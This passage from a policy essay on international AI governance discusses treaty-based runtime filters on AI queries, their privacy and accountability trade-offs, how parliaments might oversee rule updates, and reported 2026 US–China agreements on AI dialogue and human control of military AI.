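Checking inference affects privacy more directly than checking training. Ansari, drawing on work by Bernabei and colleagues, notes that monitoring each query affects the person who wrote it, and that the law is less developed than the technology. A filter in B's data centre need not show the prompts to anyone, but audits and appeals might reveal them. Even the number of refusals could reveal sensitive information. If refusals in virology tripled in one city, A might correctly guess that B was dealing with an outbreak,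 or wrongly suspect a weapons programme. Publishing only national totals, after a delay of several months, would protect users but make the figures much less useful as evidence.

Governments could also use the filter for other purposes. After a software update, a system that scores text for biological danger could score it for criticism of a government. Requiring every approver to sign protects the approvers from one another, but it does not protect their citizens, or the clinic in Kenya, from a rule that all the approvers support. *International Security Applications* presents the permanent baseline ruleset partly as a bill of rights. The ruleset could, for instance, guarantee that small private workloads always run, whatever later versions forbid. The guarantee would have to be narrow, because a dangerous model might also fit within a small workload.

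Parliaments would struggle to supervise the updates. If each version of the rules lasts three months, a ten-year agreement needs 40 versions, and no parliament will debate each one as a new treaty. States already delegate some treaty changes. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the change binds states that voted against it. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations let a state reject an amendment, as the United States did in July 2025. An opt-out preserves consent better, but if B could opt out of repairing a faulty filter, anyone looking for dangerous help would use B's servers.

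A parliament could deal with this by setting limits before it ratifies the treaty. It might let officials repair faults and adjust scores, but require a vote before the filter covers any new subject. It would need to act early, because international law offers little help afterwards. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state can escape a treaty on the ground that its government broke domestic rules on who may conclude one, but only if the violation was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. Failing to hold a committee hearing on one update to the filter would be very unlikely to meet that test.

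The people who write the filter may not be officials. Ansari cites Carey's criticism that the EU AI Act leaves private actors to define critical risks, and the same would happen under a treaty if a company's engineers decided what counted as "substantial help". Publishing the filter's rules would let citizens object to them, but attackers would also learn what to avoid.

### What the United States and China have agreed

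Just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. On another occasion, Trump said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

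Beijing was also suspicious of American proposals. Amodei's September essay called for cooperating with China on slowing AI development while keeping the restrictions on chip sales. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but the two leaders could create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.

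They went slightly further and agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two names probably mean the same thing, but a programmer encoding the texts would still need someone to confirm that they do.

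On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is probably the most useful item for runtime enforcement, because two governments that wanted a common filter would first need common tests. They can compare tests without giving each other any control over their computers.

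Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its new limits on chips and remote access. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress AI.

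The most specific commitment concerns weapons. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These are different rules, because a drone's choice of a single target is a military decision but perhaps not a major action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding appears broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which was that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

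In a runtime-enforced version, a weapon would not fire until an officer signed the order with a secret key. The signature would prove that somebody had used the key, but not that the officer had time to consider the order. Each country would also have to let the other examine its weapons to confirm that the signature requirement was built in. Bessent described no such check, and everything the two governments have announced leaves each in charge of its own systems.

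Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, they still have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.
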